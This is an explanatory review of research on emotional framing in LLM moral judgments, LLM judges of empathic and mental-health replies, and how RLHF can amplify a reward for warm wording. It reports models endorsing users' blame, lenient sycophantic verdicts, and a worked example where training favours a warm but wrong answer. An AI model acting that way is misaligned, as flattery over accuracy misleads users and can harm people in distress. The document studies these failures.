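Many people ask chatbots who was right in a quarrel, where there is no precedent to follow. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models on everyday moral situations and on claims about what people deserve. Inducing positive emotions made the models judge behaviour more acceptable, and inducing negative emotions made them judge it less acceptable. The effect reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts. It was weaker in more capable models, unlike the penalty for emotional answers.

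A verdict that changes with the tone of a story isn't always a mistake. If someone tells a story about a prank cheerfully, the reader may infer that nobody got hurt, and harm is relevant to whether the prank was wrong. To rule this out, researchers would have to state the harm in both versions of the story.

It also matters whose feelings the story describes. If a man steals a drug for his sick wife, a vivid account of her pain makes the theft look more justified, but an account of the pharmacist's fear of losing her shop makes it look worse. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes the suffering that breaking a rule would relieve, which was expected to make models more willing to break it. If an experiment finds a model more lenient after an emotional rewrite, that may only be because the rewrite favoured the rule-breaker.

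*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more controlled change, keeping every event the same and adding one sentence in which the narrator either insists on having done nothing wrong or says that friends agree. A model that judged the narrator more leniently because of this sentence would be making a clearer error, since confidence and loyal friends don't make an act right. But the error would be closer to sycophancy than to sympathy, because nothing in the added sentence makes anyone more deserving of pity.

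Sympathy can also change how a model rates a person's character. Psychologists have found that people rate victims as more moral than others who behaved identically, a pattern called the virtuous victim effect. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested models for this effect with a story about Lucia, a student who lends her iPad to a classmate. In one version the classmate returns it, and in the other she breaks it. Models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character higher when the classmate broke the iPad. On a 9-point scale, the increase was 0.5 for DeepSeek V3.1, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.9 for ChatGPT 5 Instant, 1.4 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the human study that Liu used for comparison, it was 0.5.

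Each figure averages ten answers to a single short story, so it may reflect details specific to that story, such as Lucia or her iPad. If the effect is general, sympathy could indirectly affect verdicts on guilt, because a model that finds a victim more trustworthy may believe more of her testimony. A court's instruction to ignore pity would not necessarily prevent this.

### Emotional wording in the instruction

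In 2023, Cheng Li and colleagues reported that language models did better on a range of tasks when the prompt included an emotional sentence, such as a statement that the task mattered for the user's career. Adding such sentences became popular advice for writing prompts. Later tests of polite and rude prompts found mostly small differences. All these experiments measured how well models answer, which is a poor guide to how they grade.

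The study of search-relevance judges is a better guide. If the tone of an instruction changes how severely a judge grades, two sets of single scores can be compared only when the judge had the same instruction for both.

Emotional wording does more damage when it favours one side. Xie and colleagues suggest that human judges who use a model as an assistant may unconsciously phrase their requests in emotional or value-laden terms. A clerk who asks "How much does this employer owe?" may get a different figure from one who asks "How much should this cruel employer pay?" Because the second question puts a claim about the employer inside an instruction, a model may treat the cruelty as established fact. An experiment could test this by keeping the case file fixed and changing only the question. If the award rose with "cruel", the clerk's opinion would have influenced the judgment with no evidence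 in the file to support it.

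## How well model judges agree with experts on empathy

When a judge grades comforting replies, tone is part of what it is grading, so researchers compare its scores with those of experts on supportive conversation. In the most detailed study, models' scores were closer to the experts' than crowd workers' scores were, and the models did best on the behaviours that experts themselves agreed about. The main exception, a serious one, was whether a reply dismisses someone's feelings, where the models' scores barely matched the experts'.

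### What counts as empathic communication

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes empathic communication from empathy as a character trait. The trait is how well someone understands or shares others' feelings, which a transcript can't show. Empathic communication means acknowledging a person's emotions and experiences and responding to them sensitively, so that the person feels understood. Raters can look for this in what people write.

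Their Lend an Ear framework has six such behaviours. The replies in the table are invented answers to someone who has just lost a job.

| Behaviour | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | Raises it | "What a shock. No wonder you feel lost." |
| Encouraging elaboration | Raises it | "What has worried you most since you heard?" |
| Demonstrating understanding | Raises it | "So you saw the signs for weeks, and it still knocked you flat." |
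| Giving unsolicited advice | Lowers it | "Update your CV tonight." |
| Turning to oneself | Lowers it | "I was laid off once too, and it took me a year to recover." |
| Dismissing emotions | Lowers it | "It's only a job." |

A rater scores each behaviour from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The overall score is the sum of the three good behaviours minus the sum of the three bad ones, so it ranges from −12 to 12. A reply can sound warm without scoring high. For example, "You'll find something in no time!" is friendly but doesn't address the person's fear.

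Researchers have not agreed on a single framework for empathic communication, so the 2025 study also used three older ones. Empathetic Dialogues has one general question about empathy and one each about relevance and fluency. EPITOME, designed for mental-health forums, covers whether a reply expresses warmth or concern, explores the person's feelings and communicates an understanding of them. Perceived Empathy has nine questions, most of them about whether the reply would make the person feel, for example, "validated", "accepted" or "seen".

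### Weighted kappa and the scores it can hide

Kumar and colleagues measure agreement with quadratically weighted Cohen's kappa, written $\kappa_w$. It compares the gap between two raters' scores for the same conversations with the gap that would remain if someone shuffled one rater's scores at random. For $n$ conversations with scores $x_i$ from one rater and $y_i$ from the other,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i - y_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(x_i - y_j)^2}.$$

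A value of 1 means identical scores, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the gaps between scores, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Suppose an expert and three judges score four conversations.

| Rater | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Conversation 3 | Conversation 4 | Correlation with the expert | $\kappa_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
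| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Judge A | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Judge B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Judge C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | undefined | 0.00 |

Judge A is one point off every time, so the average squared gap between its scores and the expert's is 1. Across all 16 ways of pairing one of the expert's scores with one of Judge A's, the average squared gap is 2.5, so $\kappa_w = 1 - 1/2.5 = 0.60$. Judge B is also one point off every time, but always too high. Its correlation with the expert is perfect, since correlation ignores a constant shift, and its $\kappa_w$ is also higher than Judge A's.

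Judge B can still do more harm. If a counselling service reviewed every conversation that scored below 3, it would review the first two conversations using either the expert's scores or Judge A's, but only the first using Judge B's.

Kappa penalises a constant shift only mildly. If a judge's scores are as spread out as the expert's, correlate with them at $r$ and average $d$ standard deviations higher, then $\kappa_w = r/(1 + d^2/2)$. A judge that ranked every conversation perfectly but scored each one a full standard deviation too high would get 0.67, which is usually labelled "substantial" agreement. This matters because the models' average ratings in the 2025 study were typically above the experts' and below the crowd's.

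Many studies of AI judges treat the experts' median as the correct answer and count exact matches, often using F1. Kumar and colleagues show that this can mislead. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 on EPITOME, which has a three-point scale, and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, which has a seven-point scale. But the experts agreed more on Perceived Empathy when measured by $\kappa_w$ (0.60 against 0.46). F1 counts a 5 in place of a 6 as fully wrong, and a longer scale leaves more room for such near misses.

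### The 2025 study

The study covers 200 conversations, 50 per framework, in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. The problems range from awkward social incidents and money trouble to self-harm, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026). For the three older frameworks, the researchers deliberately included conversations that crowd workers had scored very high or very low. All the supporters were people, so the study doesn't directly test how well judges grade a chatbot's support.

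Three experts rated each conversation on the components of its own framework, and the four frameworks have 21 components in total. Two of the experts were senior communications professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. All three co-authored the paper. The crowd ratings came mostly from earlier studies, with one to eleven raters per conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the same conversations. Their prompt contained guidance on empathic communication, such as validating feelings before solving problems, and three examples that experts had scored.

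The main results are for Gemini. The table gives $\kappa_w$ for the six Lend an Ear behaviours and six other components. The first column of numbers is the median $\kappa_w$ across the three pairs of experts. The other two compare the median expert rating with Gemini's rating and with the average crowd rating.

| Component | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
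| **Lend an Ear** | | | |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Turning to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| **EPITOME** | | | |
| Exploring feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
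| Communicating understanding | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| **Perceived Empathy** | | | |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Would feel validated | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| **Empathetic Dialogues** | | | |
| Empathy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Across all 21 components, median agreement with the experts was 0.60 for Gemini and 0.33 for the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its values for the individual components give 0.33.) Gemini was closer to the experts than the crowd was on 18 components. Warmth was one of the three exceptions, so crowd workers recognised a caring phrase about as well as anyone. They were much worse at judging whether a reply showed understanding or gave the person room to talk.

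Experts agreed with one another most on behaviours that are visible in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. They agreed less on whether a supporter had shown understanding, which requires guessing at intentions. Gemini's agreement with experts also tended to be higher on the components where experts agreed with one another. The correlation between the two levels of agreement was 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the crowd. Agreement among experts reached its overall median of 0.58 on ten components, and Gemini's agreement with experts reached 0.58 on nine of those.

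The results for dismissing emotions don't fit this pattern. The experts agreed moderately with each other, while Gemini's agreement with them was 0.17, close to what shuffled scores would give. In a supplementary table, agreement for all three models was between 0.11 and 0.14 with the same style of prompt, so the problem isn't specific to Gemini.

Some of the components are nearly duplicates. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, an expert's other answers predicted at least 90% of the variation in the rating. Good agreement on "validated", "affirmed" and "seen" is therefore closer to one result than to three separate results.

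The gap between models and crowd workers probably has more than one cause. The models had pages of guidance and scored examples, while most crowd workers had little or no training. EPITOME's raters had up to an hour of training, but they still matched the experts less closely than the experts matched one another on exploring feelings (0.51 against 0.76), though not on the other two components. The experts did not have the joint training that coders in this field normally get, so their agreement is a low estimate of what experts can reach.

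The component values above come from the 2025 preprint. Kumar and colleagues published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, with the same number of ratings and the same conclusions.

### Why expert disagreement limits what a judge can achieve

When experts disagree, no judge can match all of them. Suppose each expert's score is a shared view of the conversation plus a personal deviation, and that the deviations are independent. If two experts correlate at $\rho$, a perfect judge that always gave the shared view would correlate with the average of $k$ experts at only

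$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}.$$

For demonstrating understanding, $\rho$ is about 0.43. A perfect judge would therefore have a correlation of 0.66 with one expert and 0.83 with the average of three, and $\kappa_w$ can't be higher than the correlation. The gap between these limits and 1 comes from disagreement among the experts. Using more experts or asking a clearer question would raise the limit.

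The formula also explains how Gemini can agree with the experts better than they agree with one another. Averaging the experts' scores cancels some of their personal deviations, so it is easier to agree with the average than with a single expert. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, warns against taking such results as evidence that models outperform human raters. Its two clinically trained raters had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on how far a reply endorses the person's view. Two model judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the average of those raters. With just 60 double-rated items, the 0.40 could be anything from 0.04 to 0.64. Kumar and colleagues had 50 conversations per framework, so their values must be similarly uncertain.

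A fairer benchmark is how well a fourth expert would agree with the other three. Under the same assumptions, the correlation would be $\rho\sqrt{3/(1+2\rho)}$. For demonstrating understanding this gives 0.55, so Gemini's 0.59 is about what another expert would achieve. Gemini is well below the estimate on unsolicited advice (0.66 against 0.77) and far below it on dismissing emotions (0.17 against 0.60). It matches or exceeds the experts' agreement with one another on 11 of the 21 components, but the estimate for a fourth expert on only 6. The calculation is rough because it treats kappa as a correlation and the median of three ratings as an average.

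The supplementary table supports the same conclusion, though it gives lower values for Gemini on most components, such as 0.47 instead of 0.66 on unsolicited advice. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it would arise if the table compared the models with each expert separately. In this table, the median over all components is 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.40 for GPT-4o, against 0.57 for the experts. So "near-expert" describes Gemini and Claude fairly well but overstates GPT-4o's agreement. Asking Claude and GPT-4o to reason before scoring lowered their agreement on all six Lend an Ear behaviours, but raised it on most of the Perceived Empathy questions.

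Some evidence suggests that the approach works with other judges. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b score 315 individual replies on the Lend an Ear behaviours. Its average $\kappa_w$ with the experts was 0.58. They used the same group's conversations and experts, so this isn't an independent replication.

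A judge that matches experts may not be measuring how supported people feel. For six Perceived Empathy questions, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies they received. Their ratings agreed with the crowd's at a median kappa of 0.33 and with the experts' at only 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd's higher agreement is partly artificial, because the recipients and the crowd both gave generous scores, which raises kappa.

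### The Lend an Ear experiment

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to test whether coaching makes people better at comforting others (*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*). Each of 968 participants had three four-minute text chats with GPT-4o, which played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or a parent. Between chats, participants received no feedback, watched two short videos, got advice from an AI coach, or had both the videos and the coach.

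GPT-4o then scored all 2,904 conversations on the six behaviours, which the researchers had preregistered as their outcomes. Compared with no feedback, the videos raised the overall score by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98 and the combination by 1.26. One standard deviation is about 2.9 points on the scale from −12 to 12.

GPT-4o played the troubled person, coached the participants and graded them, using the same view of good support for coaching and grading. Participants may therefore have learned what this judge scores highly, whether or not it would comfort a real person. In the supplementary table of the earlier reliability study, GPT-4o agreed with experts at 0.70 on encouraging elaboration, 0.39 on demonstrating understanding and 0.11 on dismissing emotions. The reported fall in dismissive replies after coaching (0.43 standard deviations) therefore rests on a score that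 barely agrees with expert opinion. The same concern applies, less strongly, to the finding that 87% of participants thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much" while the judge agreed in only 9% of cases.

The researchers checked the scores against human preferences in a second preregistered experiment. They took 150 of the conversations, spaced evenly across GPT-4o's ranking. Each of 150 untrained raters saw ten pairs and from each pair chose the conversation they thought would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard, which gave 1,500 choices.

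| Gap between the two overall scores | Raters who chose the higher-scored conversation | Estimate from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% | 51% |
| 5 points | 73% | 65% |
| 10 points | 93% | 79% |

The raters clearly tended to prefer the conversation the judge scored higher, but only when the gap between the scores was wide. The paper equates the coach's average gain of 2.9 points with raters choosing the coached conversation about two thirds of the time. Its fitted curve gives 56 to 68%, depending on the scenario, so two thirds is near the top of the range.

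The researchers also ranked the 150 conversations using the human choices. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the judge's overall scores and 0.85 with a ranking based on GPT-4o's choices between pairs. The second correlation may be higher because GPT-4o was answering almost the same question as the raters, without going through the six behaviours.

These correlations are high partly because the sample ran from the worst conversations to the best, which makes the order easy to get right. They also don't measure whether the judge scores too high or too low. If it had added three points to every conversation, the ranking and the raters' choices would have been the same. Pairwise comparisons cancel out a rater's generosity, which may be why untrained raters agreed with the judge here although crowd workers had matched the experts poorly in 2025.

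The judge is least informative when it compares good chatbots. Four models each played the supporter in 100 simulated conversations. GPT-4o averaged 8.57 out of 12, GPT-5.1 11.27, Claude Sonnet 4.5 11.49 and Claude Opus 4.8 11.58. The top three averages are within about a third of a point, and human raters chose between conversations at random even when their scores differed by a full point.

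## What empathy scores miss in emotional-support and mental-health conversations

A reply can score high on empathy and still harm the person who receives it, because phrases such as "that sounds so painful" can accompany good or bad advice. Model judges also tend to score empathy too generously. In one benchmark of mental-health replies, four judges scored it about 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale than clinical experts did. Judges do better when the rubric describes the harmful behaviour, but they still miss some of the most dangerous replies.

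### Why a bad reply can score well

Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "My sister hasn't answered me for two days. She's done with me." The table shows three invented replies.

| Reply | Problem |
|---|---|
| "That must hurt so much. You've been nothing but good to her, and she clearly doesn't value you." | It treats a guess about the sister as a fact |
| "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Your feelings are valid, and I'm here for you." | It would fit almost any message |
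| "Two days of silence from someone you love is hard. Has she ever gone quiet like this before?" | None |

The empathy rubric in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) gives its top score to a reply that "fully acknowledges and validates". All three replies acknowledge the person's feelings, so all three could get a 4 or a 5. The description gives a judge no reason to mark the first reply down for its claim about the sister, and a judge may even count the claim as validation. If a benchmark publishes only the empathy score, the first reply can look as good as the third.

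In this example the judge followed its instructions, and the rubric was at fault. But a judge can also fail with a good rubric, either by missing the problem or by scoring nearly every reply at the top of the scale.

People write such replies too. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) collected Japanese conversations between patients and supporters from crowd workers, and reviewers checked them for "empathetic toxicity". In one example, a patient is angry that a doctor doesn't care about his suffering, and the supporter answers, "I totally understand. You should really punch him."

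No published study seems to have measured the empathy scores that an ordinary AI judge gives to replies clinicians consider harmful. Existing studies cover clinicians' judgments of harm and AI judges' empathy scores separately.

### Comfort and agreement are different things

*What Users Cannot See* measures comfort separately from agreement. GPT-5.6 answered each of 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 then recorded which of nine behaviours each reply contained and how strong each one was. A factor analysis sorted the nine into three groups of behaviours that tended to occur together.

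| Group | Behaviours | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings, affirming the person's worth, calming them | "Two days of silence would upset anyone." |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, disputing who is to blame | "Could she be ill or swamped at work?" |
| Endorse | Agreeing with a guess about motives, agreeing about who is to blame, intensifying the emotion | "She obviously doesn't care about you." |

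Soothe and Endorse had a correlation of only 0.04, so a reply's level of comfort barely predicted whether it endorsed the person's view. The next table shows, in standard deviations, how the two roles changed the replies compared with no role.

| Group | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Someone who measured only comfort would see both roles as an improvement, though the friend agreed more with the person's interpretation and the therapist agreed less. The extra endorsement was mostly agreement with the person's account of events and of who was at fault, often in a calm tone, so a judge that looked for heated language would miss much of it.

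The correlation is low partly because the judges followed a careful rubric, which required them to score validation on feelings alone and ignore who was right. A judge with a vaguer definition of empathy might give extra credit for endorsement. Endorsement is sometimes appropriate, since someone who has been treated unfairly may need to hear it. The rubric records whether a reply takes sides, but not whether it was right to do so.

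People without clinical training often overlooked endorsement. Using a simplified rubric, 94 US adults rated the replies, with about three raters per reply. By majority vote, they found 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60%) that two clinically trained annotators had both marked, compared with 86% of the instances of soothing. With so few instances of endorsement, the true rate could be anywhere from 42 to 75%.

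The raters' overall ratings didn't reflect the difference in endorsement between the roles. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend's replies averaged 2.87 for helpfulness, the therapist's 2.78 and the replies with no role 2.73. The difference in endorsement was only moderate, and people who need support themselves might rate the replies differently from raters reading about a stranger's trouble. But raters who missed much of the endorsement even with a rubric would probably not notice more of it when asked only which reply they prefer.

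The two model judges did better, agreeing with the trained annotators almost as closely on endorsement as on soothing and reframing. Agreement may be lower in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately picked replies with both high and low endorsement, and a wide spread of scores tends to raise kappa. Still, judges can detect endorsement when the rubric describes it explicitly.

### Where judges inflate scores for mental-health replies

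Badawi and colleagues used 1,000 counselling conversations, each with the original reply and nine replies by language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four AI judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini) rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes.

They measured reliability with two versions of the intraclass correlation. Consistency shows whether a judge and the experts rank the sources of the replies in the same order. Absolute agreement also requires them to give the same scores:

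$$\mathrm{ICC}_C = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E}, \qquad \mathrm{ICC}_A = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_C - MS_E)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sources and $k$ is the number of raters. $MS_R$ measures how much the sources differ, $MS_C$ measures how much the raters' average scores differ, and $MS_E$ measures the remaining variation. The extra term in the second formula grows when one rater scores everything higher than another.

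In the table, inflation is each judge's average score minus the experts' average, averaged over the four judges. The last two columns give the lowest and highest values among the judges.

| Attribute | Experts' average | Inflation | Consistency | Absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.7 | +0.49 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.48–0.84 |
| Informativeness | 4.0 | +0.08 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.68–0.92 |
| Relevance | 4.5 | +0.32 | 0.31–0.73 | 0.14–0.74 |
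| Safety | 4.7 | +0.20 | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12–0.60 |
| Empathy | 4.0 | +0.69 | 0.84–0.91 | 0.29–0.50 |
| Helpfulness | 3.9 | +0.58 | 0.73–0.90 | 0.39–0.74 |
| Understanding | 4.5 | +0.27 | 0.36–0.87 | 0.18–0.81 |

The judges inflated scores for empathy more than for any other attribute, but they ranked the sources on it much as the experts did. They also ranked guidance well, so judges can recognise poor guidance when they score it separately. A developer who looks only at empathy, or at an average of all seven attributes, is more likely to miss it.

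Badawi and colleagues describe the inflation on safety as low, but the experts' average of 4.7 was already less than 0.3 points below the maximum. The judges added 44 to 88% of the points still available on safety, and 58 to 78% on empathy. The low consistency on safety is also hard to interpret, because the experts' average safety scores for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96. With scores that close, small disagreements are enough to change the models' order.

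These reliability figures compare averages over 1,000 conversations, so they show only whether a judge can rank systems. The errors on single replies were much larger. Even after subtracting each judge's average inflation on empathy, the typical error would be about 0.9 points. A developer could therefore use these judges to compare two chatbots on empathy, but not to pick out individual conversations that need a clinician's attention.

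The paper gives the ratings for ten replies to one conversation, in which a person describes constant negative thoughts and self-consciousness about their weight. The human rating for empathy was 3 for seven of the replies and 5 for only one, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave nine of them a 5. The original reply got a human rating of 1 for guidance and 2 for helpfulness, but GPT-4o gave it a 4 for both.

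### Near-perfect scores for Japanese medical dialogues

She and her colleagues found a more extreme ceiling effect. Several models each wrote 100 short dialogues between a patient with a chronic illness and a supporter. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including empathy, harmlessness and the sense of security the dialogues gave. Three crowd workers also rated each dialogue. The table shows the scores for general empathy. LLM-jp and Swallow are small Japanese models that the researchers trained on their dataset.

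| Dialogues written by | Gemini's score | Crowd workers' score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | Undefined |
| DeepSeek (32B) | 4.25 | 4.04 | 0.72 |
| LLM-jp (13B) | 2.47 | 3.27 | 0.61 |
| Swallow (8B) | 2.30 | 3.16 | 0.46 |

Gemini gave all 100 of o3-pro's dialogues a 5 for empathy, so those scores could not be correlated with the workers' ratings. On the qualities where its scores for o3-pro varied slightly, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the other three models, the correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across all seven qualities.

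Gemini rated the two small models lower than people did, and it exaggerated the differences between models. The gap in empathy between o3-pro and Swallow was 2.7 points for Gemini and 0.9 for the crowd workers, who rated o3-pro and DeepSeek about equally. The workers also rated o3-pro about a tenth of a point below DeepSeek on harmlessness and security.

The researchers then read the dialogues on which the judge and the workers disagreed most. The o3-pro supporter's replies were polite and optimistic and offered constructive steps. One pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it wasn't too late to correct it. The workers wanted the supporter to recognise the patient's distress first, and the researchers suggest that the advice could put more pressure on a sick person. So the judge overrated correct, cheerful replies that didn't respond to how the patient felt, not replies with validating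 phrases.

The crowd workers weren't clinicians, so their ratings show what people would like to hear and not what would help them most. The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5 Flash was too weak to evaluate o3-pro, but they used only one judge, so they couldn't test this.

### Rubrics that describe the harm

Several evaluations from 2026 have judges look for particular failures in mental-health conversations. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a rubric called VERA-MH, whose items describe behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts or gave a crisis contact. On one of its five dimensions, which covers supportive conversation, a chatbot gets the worst rating if it "over-validates" in a way that may reinforce harm. A reply that sounds kind could therefore fail if it agrees with a person's hopelessness.

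The researchers simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users at different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 (read like kappa). Four AI judges, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.77 to 0.82.

But the judges recognised only 77 to 85% of the cases that the clinicians had rated as high in potential for harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the most, although it agreed with the clinicians most often overall. GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians less when users were at lower risk or revealed less about their risk, though these groups were small. These may be the cases where a chatbot most easily overlooks the danger. The conversations were simulated, and both the researchers and the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that built the benchmark.

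In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts marked 100 dialogues between a client and an AI counsellor as harmful or not, and a judge rated their severity. The judge caught 91.5 to 95.2% of the harmful dialogues, but its agreement with the experts was low (kappa 0.33 to 0.39). This could happen if most of the dialogues were harmful and the judge flagged nearly all 100. By a rough calculation from the reported rates, it recognised only about four in ten of the harmless ones. Any severity of 2 or more out of 5 counted as harmful, and a higher threshold would probably have flagged fewer harmless dialogues.

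Judges can be strict about harm and still generous about quality. *PsychoSafe* (2026) compared a judge with two human raters, one of them a PhD student in psychology, on 50 replies. Agreement was high on whether a reply refused a request and whether it referred the person elsewhere, both of which are visible in the text. But the judge scored the replies' psychological grounding 0.56 and 0.94 points higher than the two raters did. The researchers suggest that the raters applied psychological theory in general, while the judge considered only whether the reply was reasonable given a short message. They leave open which standard is better.

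### Whether expert disagreement excuses the judges

One possible defence of the judges is that experts also disagree about what makes a good reply. The best evidence for this comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three psychiatrists rated 360 language-model replies on eight factors after a 90-minute practice session with the rubric. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.20 for empathy and between 0.09 and 0.30 across all eight factors, where values below 0.40 count as poor.

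Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of good care. One looked first for direct harm, another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and the third emphasised culture and the limits of AI. The third gave 92% of the replies a 2 for boundaries, because few reminded the user that an AI had written them, not a professional.

Disagreement among experts could explain much of the inflation in empathy scores. The most lenient and the strictest psychiatrist were 1.24 points apart on empathy, more than the 0.6 to 0.8 points that separated the AI judges from the experts in the benchmark by Badawi and colleagues. Another panel of experts might have found those judges too strict.

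The argument may not apply to safety. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on psychosis, suicide and self-harm, but only slightly more than on other topics. Their ratings differed from their average by 0.60 points on suicidal thoughts and by 0.46 on attention-deficit disorder, the topic with the least disagreement. Reliability on harm may also be low because nearly all the replies seemed safe, which would leave few real differences to agree on. One psychiatrist's harm averages of about 4.7 and 4.8 support this explanation if 5 is the best score. The paper is inconsistent on that point, since its method section describes 5 as best on every factor, while its results treat a high harm score as more harmful.

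Clinicians can agree much better about safety, as they did with VERA-MH. That rubric had concrete items, and the clinicians worked for one company and had trained together on it. Jafari and colleagues warn that longer training may only teach experts to conform. This is a serious concern when experts rate warmth or boundaries, where the psychiatrists defended different standards. It matters less when they rate whether a chatbot gave a crisis number to someone planning suicide, because anyone can check that in the transcript.

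The judges' misses in the suicide-risk study are hard to excuse as differences of opinion, because a case counted as high-harm only when at least two of the three clinicians rated it so. The one exception was a three-way split, which the psychologist's rating settled. Still, one of the three clinicians dissented in about a quarter of all ratings, so some misses may be cases where a judge's rating matched the dissenter's. Comparing the judges' misses on unanimous and split cases would show how many could be due to expert disagreement.

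## How a reward for warm wording can enter training

A chat model can learn to put warm wording ahead of accuracy even if its developers never ask for warmth. This can happen if the raters or model judges who compare answers favour warm ones even slightly. A reward model learns to score answers partly on this preference, and training then exaggerates it. Some evidence supports the early steps, mainly from requests for advice, where the answers that raters prefer contain more emotional validation. Less is known about how such training changes the final model. In the most direct experiment, a reward based on users' reactions made a model side more often with people who were in the wrong, but a standard measure of emotional validation did not rise.

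### From a choice between two answers to a reward

Training a reward model means finding scores that fit the raters' choices. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards $r$:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Here $x$ is the user's question. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer whose reward is 0.5 higher has a 62% chance. So if raters choose the warmer of two equally good answers 62% of the time, the reward model learns a warmth bonus of about 0.5. It may then add this bonus to any warm answer, including a wrong one, because the choices don't show whether raters were judging quality or favoring warmth out of habit.

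### How training exaggerates a small preference

Developers want a model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the starting model, which already writes fluent text. A common objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

In this formula, $\pi_0$ gives the starting model's probabilities and $\pi$ the trained model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two are apart, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form, in which the final probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times an exponential of its reward:

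$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse training with this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, but they write $1/\beta$ in place of the $\beta$ used here. Real training only approximates the result.

Suppose a user asks whether a 20% pay rise followed by a 20% pay cut would leave her salary unchanged. The blunt answer is "No, you'd end up 4% lower." The warm answer is "What a sensible thing to check! It almost evens out, so you can relax." The numbers in the table are illustrative, with $\beta = 0.1$.

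| | Blunt, correct answer | Warm, flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Warmth bonus | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Probability before training | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after training, with the bonus | 27% | 73% |
| Probability after training, without the bonus | 98% | 2% |

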